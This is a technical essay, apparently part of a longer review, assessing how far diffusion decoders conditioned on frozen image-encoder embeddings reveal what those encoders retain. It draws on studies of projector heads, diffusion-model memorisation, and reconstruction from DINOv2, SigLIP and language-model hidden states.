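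The negative results are much less secure. Even if three samples fail to follow a change, many others might follow it, and the decoder could cause even a consistent failure. For the vertical shift, the encoder is a plausible cause, because a ResNet-50 averages its final features over all positions in the picture. For greyscale, there is reason to doubt that the information is gone.

That reason is the SimCLR experiment in which classifiers identified greyscale pictures from the projector's output with 97.4% accuracy, when guessing would score 80%. One can turn these figures into a bound on the information. With one picture in five in the minority group, the initial uncertainty is 0.72 bits. A classifier that errs 2.6% of the time leaves at most

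$$-0.026\log_2 0.026 - 0.974\log_2 0.974 \approx 0.17 \text{ bits}$$

so the projector's output held at least 0.55 of the 0.72 bits. An observer who looked only at RCDM samples would have concluded that it held almost none. The two experiments used different trained copies of SimCLR, and Chen and colleagues gave the projector 2,048 outputs instead of the usual 128, so the smaller version may really have lost more. But the decoder may also have failed to use a signal that was there, and the samples cannot settle which.

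### How close the samples come to the target

For the re-encoding check, Bordes and colleagues sorted the 50,000 validation pictures by distance from each sample's embedding. The original picture's rank is its place in this list. They also report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5.

| Encoder | Mean rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
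|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SwAV | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Supervised | 5.65 | 0.69 |

The original is nearly always the nearest image for the self-supervised encoders, but for the supervised encoder it is nearest in between 38% and 69% of cases. This range follows from the mean reciprocal rank, in which a first place counts as 1 and any lower place counts as more than 0 but at most one half.

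Bordes and colleagues attribute the supervised result to the encoder placing all pictures of a class close together, so that a small error in a sample's embedding can change its nearest neighbour. Self-supervised training tends to push individual pictures apart. The rank therefore depends on how close together the embeddings are as well as on the decoder's error, and a rank of 5.65 does not by itself mean that the supervised decoder is worse than DINO's.

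Crowding also limits what a perfect rank can show. Suppose the nearest other validation picture is at a distance of 10 from the target embedding $h$. By the triangle inequality, any sample whose embedding is less than 5 from $h$ is closer to the original than to any other picture. If changing the colour of a dog's collar moves the embedding by only 1, a sample with the wrong collar colour can still get a perfect rank.

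Counting bits suggests the same thing. Picking one picture out of 50,000 takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits. The class alone can supply about 10 of these, since there are 1,000 classes. That leaves 50 pictures per class, which six well-chosen yes-or-no facts could tell apart. A mean rank of 1.00 is good evidence that the samples correspond to the right picture, but very little evidence that they preserve details such as collars, latches or the direction of a shadow.

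The distance comparisons are more specific, though they cover only one picture in DINO's embedding space and one in the space of SimCLR's projector. Bordes and colleagues compared RCDM's samples with other images, including copies of the original that they had flipped, cropped, recoloured, turned to greyscale or solarised (a change that inverts the brighter tones). They report that the samples were much closer to $h$ than the other images were. (In a similar comparison, samples from IC-GAN, an earlier generator that also takes an embedding as input, were further from $h$ than RCDM's.) If a greyscale copy lies further from $h$ than the samples do, a sample that differed from the original only in lacking colour should have been further away too.

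Samples from projector embeddings usually differ from the original image in background and other details. If the samples from SimCLR's projector did too, then images with visibly different content were embedded closer to the original than lightly altered copies of it were. That would support the claim that the projector ignores much of the background. It would also mean that the projector had not become fully invariant to the alterations it was trained on, which fits the greyscale result of Chen and colleagues better than it fits the projector samples.

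### Using the decoder to diagnose encoders

Bordes and colleagues also used RCDM to investigate a VICReg encoder that generalised poorly. They had trained it with cropping as the only augmentation, so nothing in training changed the pictures' colours. A linear probe on its embeddings reached 95% accuracy on the training pictures but only about 20% on the validation pictures. The samples suggested a reason for this gap, since the decoder, given the embedding of a guitar, reproduced the original's colours but nothing of its shape.

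This is the shortcut of matching crops by colour alone, which Chen and colleagues suspected in 2020. In their experiments, strengthening the colour distortion from one-eighth of the standard level to the full level raised SimCLR's probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The samples, the probe and these earlier experiments all support the same conclusion, and I would call this the most convincing of the diagnostic uses, except that "lost its shape" slightly overstates the result. An accuracy of 20% is still 200 times better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Some of that could come from colour alone, since many classes have typical colours, but the embedding may also retain some shape information that the decoder didn't use.

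A related experiment followed a VICReg encoder through training, with a new decoder for each of three stages: after one epoch (a single pass through the training pictures), after five and after 50. After one epoch, the embedding of a parrot produced vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five, the shapes were already better defined. Bordes and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns colour and texture first and accurate shapes later. A decoder that ignored the embedding would have matched the parrot's colours only by chance, so colour must have been available in the embedding after one epoch, while the object's identity was at best hard to use.

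Any claim about what training adds requires comparison with an untrained network. Random weights mix a picture's pixels together but preserve some information, which a decoder trained on the output can use. Bordes and colleagues decoded a satellite photograph of the Earth from an untrained ResNet-50, a supervised one and one trained with DINO. This comparison is a single illustration without a measurement. The photograph is also unlike most of ImageNet, which matters because, in an experiment with Cityscapes street-scene masks, they traced failures on unfamiliar images mainly to the decoder. Repeating the backbone and projector comparisons with untrained networks would have shown how much of the retained detail is due to training.

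The last diagnostic use concerns adversarial examples, pictures with small changes designed to mislead a network. Bordes and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how each pixel affects a classifier's loss and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps the attacker. They altered a picture of a dog so that a classifier on top of each encoder would label it a lion, then decoded the embedding of the altered picture. With the supervised encoder, the decoded images showed lions even when $\epsilon$ was too small for the change to be visible. With SimCLR and SwAV, the decoded images still showed dogs until the change was clearly visible. Bordes and colleagues took this as a sign that self-supervised representations are more robust.

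Direct measurements of robustness don't support this for those two encoders. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of attack to ImageNet classifiers with a ResNet-50 backbone, changing each pixel by a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. The supervised model lost 50% of its accuracy, SimCLR 65% and SwAV 69%. They attribute the result to contrastive training pushing apart even pictures of the same class, which spreads each class out and leaves many pictures close to a boundary.

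Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy dispute that conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), where they tested seven self-supervised models with a wider range of attacks. On average, the supervised model lost 55% of its accuracy, SimCLR 53% and SwAV 57%, while four others, including Barlow Twins and VICReg, lost between 46% and 49%. Some self-supervised encoders seem more robust, but the two in RCDM's main figure are about as fragile as the supervised one, or more so.

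The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as a failure. Bordes and colleagues mention that the attacked dog sometimes received the label of another breed. An accuracy score counts that as an error, but someone looking at the samples still sees a dog. Turning a dog into a lion is also a larger change than most attacks need to make. The decoder did show something about where the attack moved this picture's embedding, but not how often attacks succeed.

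### Later evidence on projectors

The idea that projectors discard detail predates 2021. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reconstructed pictures from both sides of a projector with Deep Image Prior, which fits a fresh network to each picture. Reconstructions from before the projector kept most of the colour, shape, location and orientation, while those from after it kept only the most distinctive features. Researchers have since tested the claim with known attributes, probes at every layer, and theory.

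The closest follow-up is *Guillotine Regularization* by Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), named after the practice of cutting off a network's last layers. They rendered 3D objects while controlling each object's rotation, the colour of the floor, and the colour and position of a spotlight, then trained linear models to predict these settings from each layer of a SimCLR network. The predictions were best before the projector, which confirms the main RCDM finding with known attributes. Rotation was easiest to predict from the last block of the backbone, but the spotlight's colour was easiest to predict from the block before it, so the backbone also loses some information rather than keeping everything for the projector to discard.

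They also used RCDM to test why projectors lose detail. They trained one SimCLR network in the usual way, on altered copies of the same picture, and another on pairs of different pictures from the same class. They then decoded a dog's embedding from the backbone and from each of three projector layers. The breed disappeared in the last projector layers of the first network but survived in every layer of the second. ImageNet classes distinguish dog breeds, so keeping the breed helped the second network match its training pairs. A linear probe also identified the class more accurately from that network's projector than from its backbone. This comparison is stronger evidence than the original one because the projectors had the same design and only the training pairs differed. So whether a small projector loses the breed depends on what the loss rewards.

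Xue, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning*, show in a simplified model how this could happen. Their network has two linear layers, the first standing for the backbone and the second for the projector. Each input feature $i$ has a strength $\phi_i$, and the training alterations scramble it with probability $\alpha_i$ and add noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For the features that the network learns at all, the weight after layer $l$ is

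$$\gamma_i^{\,l}, \qquad \gamma_i = \sqrt{\frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,\phi_i}{\phi_i^2+\sigma^2}}$$

If two features are equally strong, but the alterations never touch the first and scramble the second, perhaps a colour, three times out of four, the second has half the weight of the first after the backbone and a quarter after the projector. It is still present in both embeddings, but a decoder trained for a limited time could easily use it at half weight and miss it at a quarter. The samples would then look as if the projector had deleted it. Xue and colleagues also prove that in nonlinear networks the earlier layer can learn features that are completely absent from the later one. A feature missing from the samples may therefore be either weakened or absent in the projector embedding, and samples alone do not show which.

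*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) provides some evidence that real projectors both discard information and make information harder to extract. In a small SimCLR network, accuracy fell from the backbone to the projector by 14.7 points for a linear probe and 11.9 for a nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's advantage grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points, so some of the missing information had only become harder to extract, but most of the drop remained even with the nonlinear probe.

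The same study reports that the projector reduced the spread among rotated copies of a picture about 22-fold. Spread is a squared distance, and the projector also brought different classes 3.9 times closer together, which is a 15-fold reduction when squared. Most of the 22-fold change is therefore a general shrinking of the space. Relative to the distance between classes, rotated copies moved closer together by a factor of only about 1.2.

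Chaudhry also examined the published projectors of DINO, VICReg and Barlow Twins. DINO's projector compresses its input into fewer dimensions, while losses that explicitly penalise correlated outputs, such as VICReg's, push the projector to spread its output over more dimensions. Barlow Twins also has a loss of this second type, which may be why RCDM samples from its projector looked so much like those from its backbone. If so, the exception is due more to the training objective than to any fault in the decoder.

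Work on the rank of embeddings, the number of independent directions in which they vary, fits the general pattern for contrastive methods. *Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) found a lower rank after the projector than before it. According to Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, the reduction occurs mainly in whichever layer feeds the loss. Without a projector, that layer is the end of the backbone, so the backbone's output loses many of its directions. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue that a good projector should filter out whatever the contrastive loss doesn't need, because this leaves the backbone free to keep it. None of these three results identifies which visual attributes are lost, so they support the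 amount of variation in the projector samples more than any particular interpretation of it.

Projectors also make it easier to find which objects usually appear together, such as a fork and a plate. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, cut single objects out of their backgrounds and tested whether an encoder gave similar vectors to those that usually co-occur. Two random crops of an ImageNet picture seem to show different kinds of object about 15% of the time, so training regularly pulls the vectors of such objects together. For DINO, the correlation between vector similarity and real co-occurrence rose from 0.09 at the end of the backbone to 0.33 in the projector's second layer. Accuracy at matching objects to their own category fell steadily, from 92.9% to 86.0% at the last projector layer.

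The projector samples that changed class may therefore reflect both lost and retained information. Bordes and colleagues treated them as a sign of lost information, which is consistent with the falling category accuracy. But if a projector places forks near plates, a decoder that draws a plate for a fork is also using information in the embedding about the kind of scene in which forks appear. Anyone comparing the samples would have to look for a shared setting as well as a shared object, and a shared setting is easy to miss in only seven or nine images.

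## Testing the decoder: Cityscapes masks and unique labels

Most comparisons in the RCDM study used only one decoder per embedding, so the samples could not show whether a feature came from the encoder or the decoder. A simple way to tell is to keep the encoder frozen and train another decoder on different pictures. If the samples change, the encoder cannot be the cause. Another way is to replace the embedding with a condition that contains no visual information, so anything specific in the samples must come from the decoder's memory.

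### Street masks and the wrong training data

Bordes and colleagues tried the first approach after testing RCDM on pictures unlike ImageNet photographs. They took a decoder trained on ImageNet with DINO embeddings and gave it the embeddings of microscope images of cells, a photo of a statue, sketches, cartoons and segmentation masks from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. A segmentation mask replaces every object in a photograph with a flat patch of colour that marks its type, such as blue for cars and purple for road. The samples generally shared some features with the originals, but the decoder worked poorly on the masks.

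Bordes and colleagues tested whether DINO had discarded the layout of the street, as the fixed-or-varying reading implies. This was plausible because the encoder, like the first decoder, had trained only on ImageNet. They trained another RCDM on Cityscapes masks, keeping the same frozen encoder, and its samples almost matched the original masks. Both decoders received the same embeddings, so the researchers attributed most of the failure to the ImageNet decoder.

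Bayes' rule shows why even a very good ImageNet decoder would fail here:

$$p(x \mid h) \;\propto\; p(h \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The factor $p(h \mid x)$ measures how well a picture $x$ fits the embedding, and $p(x)$ is how common such pictures are in the decoder's training data. A street mask fits its own embedding perfectly, but ImageNet has almost no flat-coloured diagrams of streets, so $p(x)$ is close to zero and the decoder draws something more like a photograph. A real decoder may also make little use of the directions in embedding space that distinguish one mask from another, because training on photographs does little to teach the network to use directions that hardly vary among them.

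Bordes and colleagues do not say whether the second decoder's training data included the masks they decoded. If it did, the decoder might have memorised the masks and used each embedding only to select the matching one. Selecting one mask out of 3,000, for example, takes fewer than 12 bits, far fewer than describing where every car and pedestrian stands. Swapping the decoder would still prove that the embedding held information the ImageNet decoder had not used, but that information might only identify the mask.

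A larger experiment supports the main point. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes training image decoders on the output of a frozen encoder, using up to about 73 million pictures from the web, an image generator and a set of rendered text. Adding web and generated pictures to ImageNet barely improved the reconstruction of text, but adding pictures of text improved it substantially. Without the pictures of text, a researcher could have concluded that the encoder blurs letters, and the large number of training pictures would have made that conclusion look safe.

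Bordes and colleagues advise that "one should train or fine-tune RCDM on any target dataset" before using it there. This is good advice, but a decoder trained on street masks will draw a street mask from almost any embedding, with road along the bottom and buildings at the sides. These features stay fixed because all the training pictures have them. Base rates therefore have to come from the new decoder, since an attribute that was rare on ImageNet may be nearly universal in the target data. Target datasets also tend to be small, and a diffusion model can memorise a small training set.

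### Labels that belong to one picture

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied when this happens. They start from the best possible solution to the training loss. With a finite training set, that solution averages only over training pictures. Let $c_n$ be the condition attached to training picture $x_n$. In the notation used for RCDM, the best estimate of the clean picture is

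$$\hat{x}_0^{*}(x_t,c)=\sum_{n:\,c_n=c} w_n\,x_n,\qquad w_n\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_n\rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The weights $w_n$ add up to 1 and are larger for training pictures closer to the noisy image. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight moves to one picture, so a model that minimised its loss perfectly could only reproduce its training data. If just one training picture has condition $c$, its weight is 1 from the start, and every sample the model produces for $c$ is that picture, whatever the starting noise.

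Real models don't reach this solution, and Gu and colleagues measured how close they come. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. They counted a sample as memorised if its pixel distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the next nearest. They compared models trained with no labels, with the true class labels, and with a different meaningless label for each image.

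| Training pictures | No labels | True classes | One label per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 56% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 23% | 99.7% |

On the smaller subsets, more than 95% of samples from the models with unique labels were copies within 8,000 epochs. Memorisation was slower on all 50,000 pictures, but more than 65% of samples from the model with unique labels were copies within 12,000 epochs, compared with none from the model without labels.

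Labels do not need to be meaningful to affect memorisation. When Gu and colleagues replaced the ten true classes with ten random ones, memorisation stayed at about the same level. It depended instead on how many pictures shared a label. Giving 5,000 pictures the same label led to about 10% memorisation, while dividing them at random among 1,000 labels, or five pictures per label on average, led to more than 90%.

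An image embedding is about as specific as such a label, since it usually belongs to one picture. The formula for the best solution therefore applies to RCDM too, and the loss on its training pictures is lowest when it recalls them perfectly. Identifying one of ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures takes about 20 bits. If an encoder kept those bits and discarded nearly everything else about a training photograph, a decoder with a good enough memory would still return the right dog, collar and lawn in every sample, and every attribute would look encoded.

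RCDM passes all embeddings through the same layers, so what it learns from one photo of a dog affects the images it generates for similar photos. A model that learns a separate vector for each arbitrary label has no such link between related pictures. This difference should make memorising harder for RCDM, though Gu and colleagues did not test embeddings.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, came closer to that case. They grouped CIFAR-10 pictures into clusters by their DINOv2 features and used the clusters as class labels, so that pictures with the same label looked alike. They retrained a diffusion model for different numbers of clusters and compared its denoising error on training and held-out pictures:

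$$G = \frac{L_{\text{val}} - L_{\text{train}}}{L_{\text{train}}}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the error is 10% higher on pictures the model has not trained on. The gap grew as the clusters became finer, so meaningful conditions also make a model denoise its training pictures better than new ones. This is a weaker finding than copying, because a model can do that without reproducing any of its training pictures.

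The gap grew mostly at high noise levels and not at all at low ones. Sampling settles the layout at high noise, so memory tied to the condition probably affects layout more than texture. In another experiment, Kaiser and Kollmann made a model denoise small patches separately and then joined them, so the model couldn't use relationships between distant parts of a picture. The gap shrank dramatically, which is consistent with this. Anyone studying an encoder through samples should therefore be careful with poses and backgrounds, which are also the attributes people notice first.

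### Is RCDM recalling its training pictures?

Bordes and colleagues anticipated the objection. Their main reply is that they decoded pictures from ImageNet's validation set, which the decoder never trained on. The decoder could not have memorised those pictures, so when its samples reproduce the pose of a dog in one of them, information about the pose must have come through the embedding.

They also decoded mixtures of two embeddings and got pictures with features of both originals. A decoder that could only return training pictures would not produce these. They searched the ImageNet training set for the nearest neighbours of RCDM's samples and judged them new and far enough from any training picture.

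The distances that Bordes and colleagues measured are even better evidence against exact copying. A copy of a training picture has the same embedding as that picture, so it can't be closer to the target $h$ than the nearest training picture is. In both examples they measured, RCDM's samples were closer than that, so none of those samples can be an exact copy.

The scale of the training also makes wholesale copying unlikely. To exceed 65%, the model of Gu and colleagues needed up to 12,000 passes through its training set. The same number of passes through ImageNet would process more than 15 billion pictures. Larger pictures are also harder to memorise, and RCDM works at 256 by 256 pixels. Without labels, a model could memorise almost all of a training set of about 8,000 pictures at 8 by 8 pixels, but of only about 1,000 at 32 by 32.

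Partial copying is harder to rule out. Suppose an encoder discards backgrounds, and the decoder has trained on a photo of a similar dog on a porch. Given the embedding of a held-out dog photo, the decoder might add a porch in every sample, and the porch would seem to come from the embedding. The nearest-neighbour search could easily miss this, because Bordes and colleagues measured distance in the encoder's own embedding space. If the encoder ignores backgrounds, sharing a porch doesn't bring two pictures closer in that space. A search by pixels, or with an unrelated encoder that is sensitive to backgrounds, would be a better test.

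Comparing samples with the held-out originals solves most of the memorisation problem. A porch the decoder memorised from another photo will usually be wrong for a held-out picture. If the samples have the right background much more often than the base rate across many held-out pictures, the embedding must carry information about backgrounds, because the cross-entropy bound holds on those pictures whatever the decoder has memorised. The finding that backbone samples keep the background and pose of validation pictures rests on this kind of comparison, so memorisation is not a serious problem for it. Memorisation is a bigger problem for claims that rest only on the samples agreeing with each other.

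The risk of copying is highest when the decoder is fine-tuned on a small target dataset, as advised. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, on ImageNet photographs from ten classes. With 400 pictures, 47% of samples were copies when the prompt included the class name, and 22% when every prompt was "a picture". With 2,000 pictures, both figures were below 1%. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, produced no copies at its lowest setting even with 400 pictures. So a few thousand target pictures, light fine-tuning and a held-out set should avoid most exact copying, although a decoder that takes embeddings might need more pictures than one that takes ten class names.

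### Faces from a language model's hidden states

The opposite mistake is to treat a decoder's failure as proof that the information is gone. Yu and colleagues did this with faces and the hidden states of a language model, which are the vectors it computes internally for each part of its input. They turned each picture into 1,024 codes, chosen from a list of 16,384, and gave these to the language model with a text prompt. A diffusion decoder then received the hidden states at the 1,024 picture positions through cross-attention.

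The control run compared two decoders with the same architecture, data and settings. One received the codes' vectors from before they entered the language model, and it drew faces. The other received the hidden states and drew pure noise, so Yu and colleagues concluded that the blurred contours from their first decoder had come from that decoder's prior.

The control doesn't support the explanation about the prior very well. If the first decoder could draw contours from its prior alone, a second decoder trained on faces should have done the same. Its pure noise output suggests that something went wrong in training or sampling, perhaps because hidden states have a very different scale from the vectors that worked. One could test the prior by giving the decoder hidden states from the wrong picture, or blank ones, and checking whether the contours remain, but Yu and colleagues report no such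 test.

Other results in the same study suggest that the quality of this decoder's output is a poor guide to the information in its condition. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues conditioned the decoder on a table of vectors that they had averaged over many faces until the vectors were nearly identical. The decoder produced pure noise. Its output was better when the condition was a table of random numbers, which contains no visual information.

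Another experiment used one table of 64 more varied vectors, built from about 99,000 faces, for every picture. Reconstructions of ten unseen faces scored 0.775 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.877 when the decoder received each picture's own codes. With 1,024 vectors in the table, the score rose to 0.879. But a table shared by every picture can't specify which face to draw. If the reconstructions resembled the individual faces, the details must have reached the decoder some other way, possibly through a partly noised copy of the original.

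Yu and colleagues allow that a small amount of visual signal may survive in the hidden states, because an extra training loss for predicting the picture's code vectors from those states went down. This is weak evidence, since such a loss can fall even if the model learns only the average code vector. The skin analyses that the language model wrote are also weaker evidence than they seem. Yu and colleagues judged them by length, structure and terminology, and found little difference between training on 50 examples and on 1,000. They attribute this to information about skin that the language model already contained.

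A theorem gives a better reason to doubt that the information is gone. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models give different hidden states for different sequences of discrete inputs. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact input text from the hidden states. Yu and colleagues fed in their pictures as discrete codes, so if the theorem's conditions hold for their fine-tuned model, the hidden states determine all 1,024 codes, which were enough to draw a clear face.

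This doesn't make the codes easy to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) distinguishes the two for text, where the hidden states determine a single correct input but computing it efficiently is difficult. The more modest claim that the face is hard for a diffusion decoder to extract would be compatible with the theorem.

Even that claim depends on the decoder and the model. *SCALER* (2026) compares two small networks, a two-layer transformer and a plain two-layer network, that reconstruct visual features from the hidden states of a vision-language model. The transformer did much better at every layer tested. From the tenth layer on, an AI judge found nearly all of its reconstructions related to the original picture and rated their relevance at 7 to 8 out of 10. These scores measure subject matter, so they don't show that fine detail survives, but they are hard to reconcile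 with the claim by Yu and colleagues that losing the visual content is a fundamental property of training transformers to generate text. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) treats hidden states of this kind as a privacy risk, because someone who intercepts them between two computers running parts of one model could try to reconstruct the user's picture.

To find out whether the hidden states contain usable information about a face, Yu and colleagues would first need a decoder that draws ordinary faces when the condition is blank. They could then compare its denoising error on held-out pictures when it receives the correct hidden states and when it receives another face's. A lower error with the correct hidden states would show that they do contain usable information, even if the samples looked nothing like the face.

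## DINOv2 and SigLIP: one embedding, little or much variation

The Cityscapes experiment changed the pictures a decoder trained on, but a decoder's samples also depend on which picture it is trained to draw for each embedding. In *Conditional Diffusion on Web-Scale Image Pairs Leads to Diverse Image Variations*, Kumar, Houlsby and Hoogeboom (2024) trained diffusion decoders of the same design on features from the frozen encoder DINOv2. The samples were nearly identical when the decoder had to reproduce the embedded picture, but varied widely when it had to draw a different picture from the same web page.

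### Near-copies of the original

Kumar and colleagues studied image variations, which are new pictures that share a given picture's subject. Researchers usually produce them by fine-tuning a text-to-image model to reproduce pictures from their frozen embeddings. The resulting models generate variations even though their training rewards exact copies. Kumar and colleagues suggested that the embedding may have lost detail that the decoder has to fill in, or that the model's earlier training on captions may keep it from copying.

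Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a decoder from scratch, without any text. It works directly on pixels and receives DINOv2's tokens through cross-attention, only at its lowest resolution. Within 100,000 training steps, its samples nearly matched the original picture. The three samples shown for each picture, drawn with guidance set to zero, differ only in slight, low-level details. They got the same result for four ImageNet validation pictures with SigLIP, an image-text encoder that resembles CLIP but uses a different contrastive loss.

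The samples match both their originals and each other, so a strong prior can't easily explain the agreement. But Kumar and colleagues judged the match by eye, and three samples are too few to show that a small detail never changes.

They suggest that text-to-image training may be the main source of variation in existing tools. This is plausible, but the comparison is confounded by a difference in inputs. Two of those tools, IP-Adapter and Stable Diffusion Image Variations, use CLIP's image embedding, which is usually a single vector, while the new decoder received a sequence of tokens. Giving the same tokens to two decoders, one pretrained on text-to-image generation and one not, would separate the two explanations.

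### Patch tokens against a pooled vector

A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 colour values. When RCDM decoded a backbone embedding of such a picture, it received 2,048 numbers, or one for every 96 colour values. The base-sized DINOv2 produces 256 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, which is also 196,608 numbers. At any fixed precision, a pooled vector must leave much of the picture undetermined, while a full grid of tokens could in principle determine all of it.

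The grid also preserves position. If a dog moves from the left of a picture to the right, different tokens describe it, so a decoder can recover its position, but the average of the tokens may hardly change.

Kumar and colleagues compared pooled and patch tokens only on the web-page task, where patch tokens gave better images with both encoders. They did not train a decoder to reproduce pictures from DINOv2's pooled token alone. RCDM's decoders differ from theirs in encoder and architecture as well as pooling, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of pooling.

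*RADIO1D* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of pooling within one encoder, DINOv3, the next version of DINOv2. A linear classifier used the encoder's features to predict which kind of object each part of a scene belongs to, and was scored from 0 to 100 on how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones. It scored 54.8 with all 1,024 tokens, 51.2 after neighbouring tokens were averaged until 256 remained, 36.5 with 16, and 12.8 with a single averaged vector. The last drop probably overstates the loss of information, because a linear classifier that receives one vector for a whole scene cannot tell positions apart.

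A single vector can do much better if its encoder is trained for the purpose. Heinrich and colleagues' encoder, RADIO1D, learns to put the most important content of a picture into its first token, and that token alone scored 40.2. The comparison favours RADIO1D somewhat, since a trained decoder expands the token into a grid before passing it to the classifier. Even so, one vector can evidently hold the rough layout of a scene. Small text is harder to preserve. When Heinrich and colleagues connected RADIO1D to a language model and cut its output from 256 tokens to one, the score on questions about documents fell from 93.2 to 51.1. On MMMU, a test of complex reasoning with images, it fell only from 50.7 to 46.9, perhaps partly because the language model can answer some of those questions with little help from the picture.

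A patch token may describe more than its own square of the image. In SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, Heinrich and colleagues found three patch tokens that summarise the whole image, at the same positions in every picture. So if a decoder still draws a corner correctly without the tokens for that corner, the information may have come from a token elsewhere in the grid.

### Training on pairs of related pictures

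For their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the frozen encoder and the general design of the decoder but changed the target. Their data came from Episodic WebLI, a collection that groups images by web address. A page about dolphins, for example, probably has several pictures of dolphins. They removed pairs whose embeddings were too dissimilar, along with near-duplicates, which left about 50 million pairs. With $x$ as the picture to draw and $y$ as another picture from the same page, the loss is

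$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - g_\theta(x_t, t, f(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $g_\theta$ is the decoder's estimate of the clean picture. Setting $y = x$ gives ordinary reconstruction. The decoder trained on pairs, which they call Semantica, keeps the general subject of a picture and varies much of the rest.

A perfect decoder trained this way would draw its samples from

$$p_{\text{pairs}}(x \mid h) = \int p(x \mid y)\,p(y \mid h)\,dy$$

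Here $p(y \mid h)$ is the distribution over pictures that could have produced the embedding $h$, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution over pictures that share a page with $y$. Even if the encoder is perfect, so that $h$ identifies $y$ exactly, the samples still vary as much as the pictures that share a page with $y$. If $y$ shows a dolphin under a grey sky, and 70% of the pictures paired with it have blue skies, 70% of the samples will have blue skies. Under the fixed-or-varying reading, the sky would count as discarded no matter how much the encoder recorded.

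Kumar and colleagues' tests of guidance show this with real pictures. Given a photo of a dog with a child, Semantica drew just a dog when guidance was zero. As guidance increased, the right breed appeared, and then the child. For a photo of a bedroom, the bed appeared at every setting, but a chair appeared only at high ones. DINOv2's features for each photo were the same throughout, so they must have carried some information about the breed, the child and the chair even when the samples left these out. A child in one picture makes a child in a related picture only somewhat more likely, and guidance exaggerates that weak tendency.

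Semantica can still provide evidence that the embedding encodes an attribute. If samples from photos with children contain children more often than samples from similar photos without them, the information must have passed through the embedding. But variation in an attribute across samples doesn't show that the embedding discarded it.

The same study shows why common image scores don't distinguish copying from varying. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of images in a classifier's features, and lower is better. A model that copied every test picture would get a nearly perfect FID. Kumar and colleagues instead gave each model one picture from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, generated ten samples per picture, and compared these with 10,000 real pictures. They also measured recall, the share of real pictures that lie close to some sample, where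 "close" depends on how far apart the samples are. If a model only copies, its samples for a picture coincide, so the allowed distance and the recall both fall to zero. Semantica's FID on this test was 18.5, compared with 20.2 for IP-Adapter, the best of the three older tools. High recall is useful for making variations, but in a study of an encoder it could mean the decoder is adding variety of its own.

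### IC-GAN and RCDM on the same embeddings

IC-GAN, whose samples landed further from their targets than RCDM's, has a similar mismatch between embedding and target. It trains against a second network that tries to distinguish its images from real ones. For each embedding, the real examples include up to 50 training pictures with the nearest embeddings, so IC-GAN learns to generate images like those neighbours, whereas RCDM learns to generate the embedded picture itself.

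Bordes and colleagues gave SwAV embeddings of the same pictures to both RCDM and IC-GAN, and IC-GAN's samples also varied more. Poor image quality is unlikely to be the reason, because the models had similar FIDs (21.6 for IC-GAN and 19.0 for RCDM) in a separate test that used slightly noisy embeddings of training pictures. Someone who had only IC-GAN would have attributed the variation to SwAV, when IC-GAN's training had encouraged it. But the two models are also different kinds of generator, so this comparison is less clean than the one between Semantica and the reconstruction decoder.

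Neighbours in embedding space also differ from neighbours on a web page. IC-GAN treats two pictures as neighbours when the encoder gives them similar vectors, so whatever varies among them changes the embedding relatively little. IC-GAN's samples can therefore help show what a picture has in common with the results that an image search using the encoder would rank highest, but they do not show what the embedding leaves undetermined.

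For that, the decoder's training target has to be the same picture that was embedded. Kumar and colleagues mention that a frozen encoder lets one compute all the embeddings in advance, which saves a lot of processing. But if the training code then flips half of the target pictures at random, the flipped pictures no longer match their stored embeddings. The samples will face left and right equally often, even if the encoder records direction perfectly.

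### Reconstructing pictures from SigLIP features

More recent work has measured how much of an image can be recovered from frozen patch tokens, mostly with decoders that produce a single image. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares SigLIP with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but is also trained to write captions, predict masked parts of images and match its own outputs across views. For each encoder, a small decoder was trained on 115,000 photographs to minimise squared pixel error. At 224 by 224 pixels, the decoder received 14 × 14 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, the same as the number of colour values in the image.

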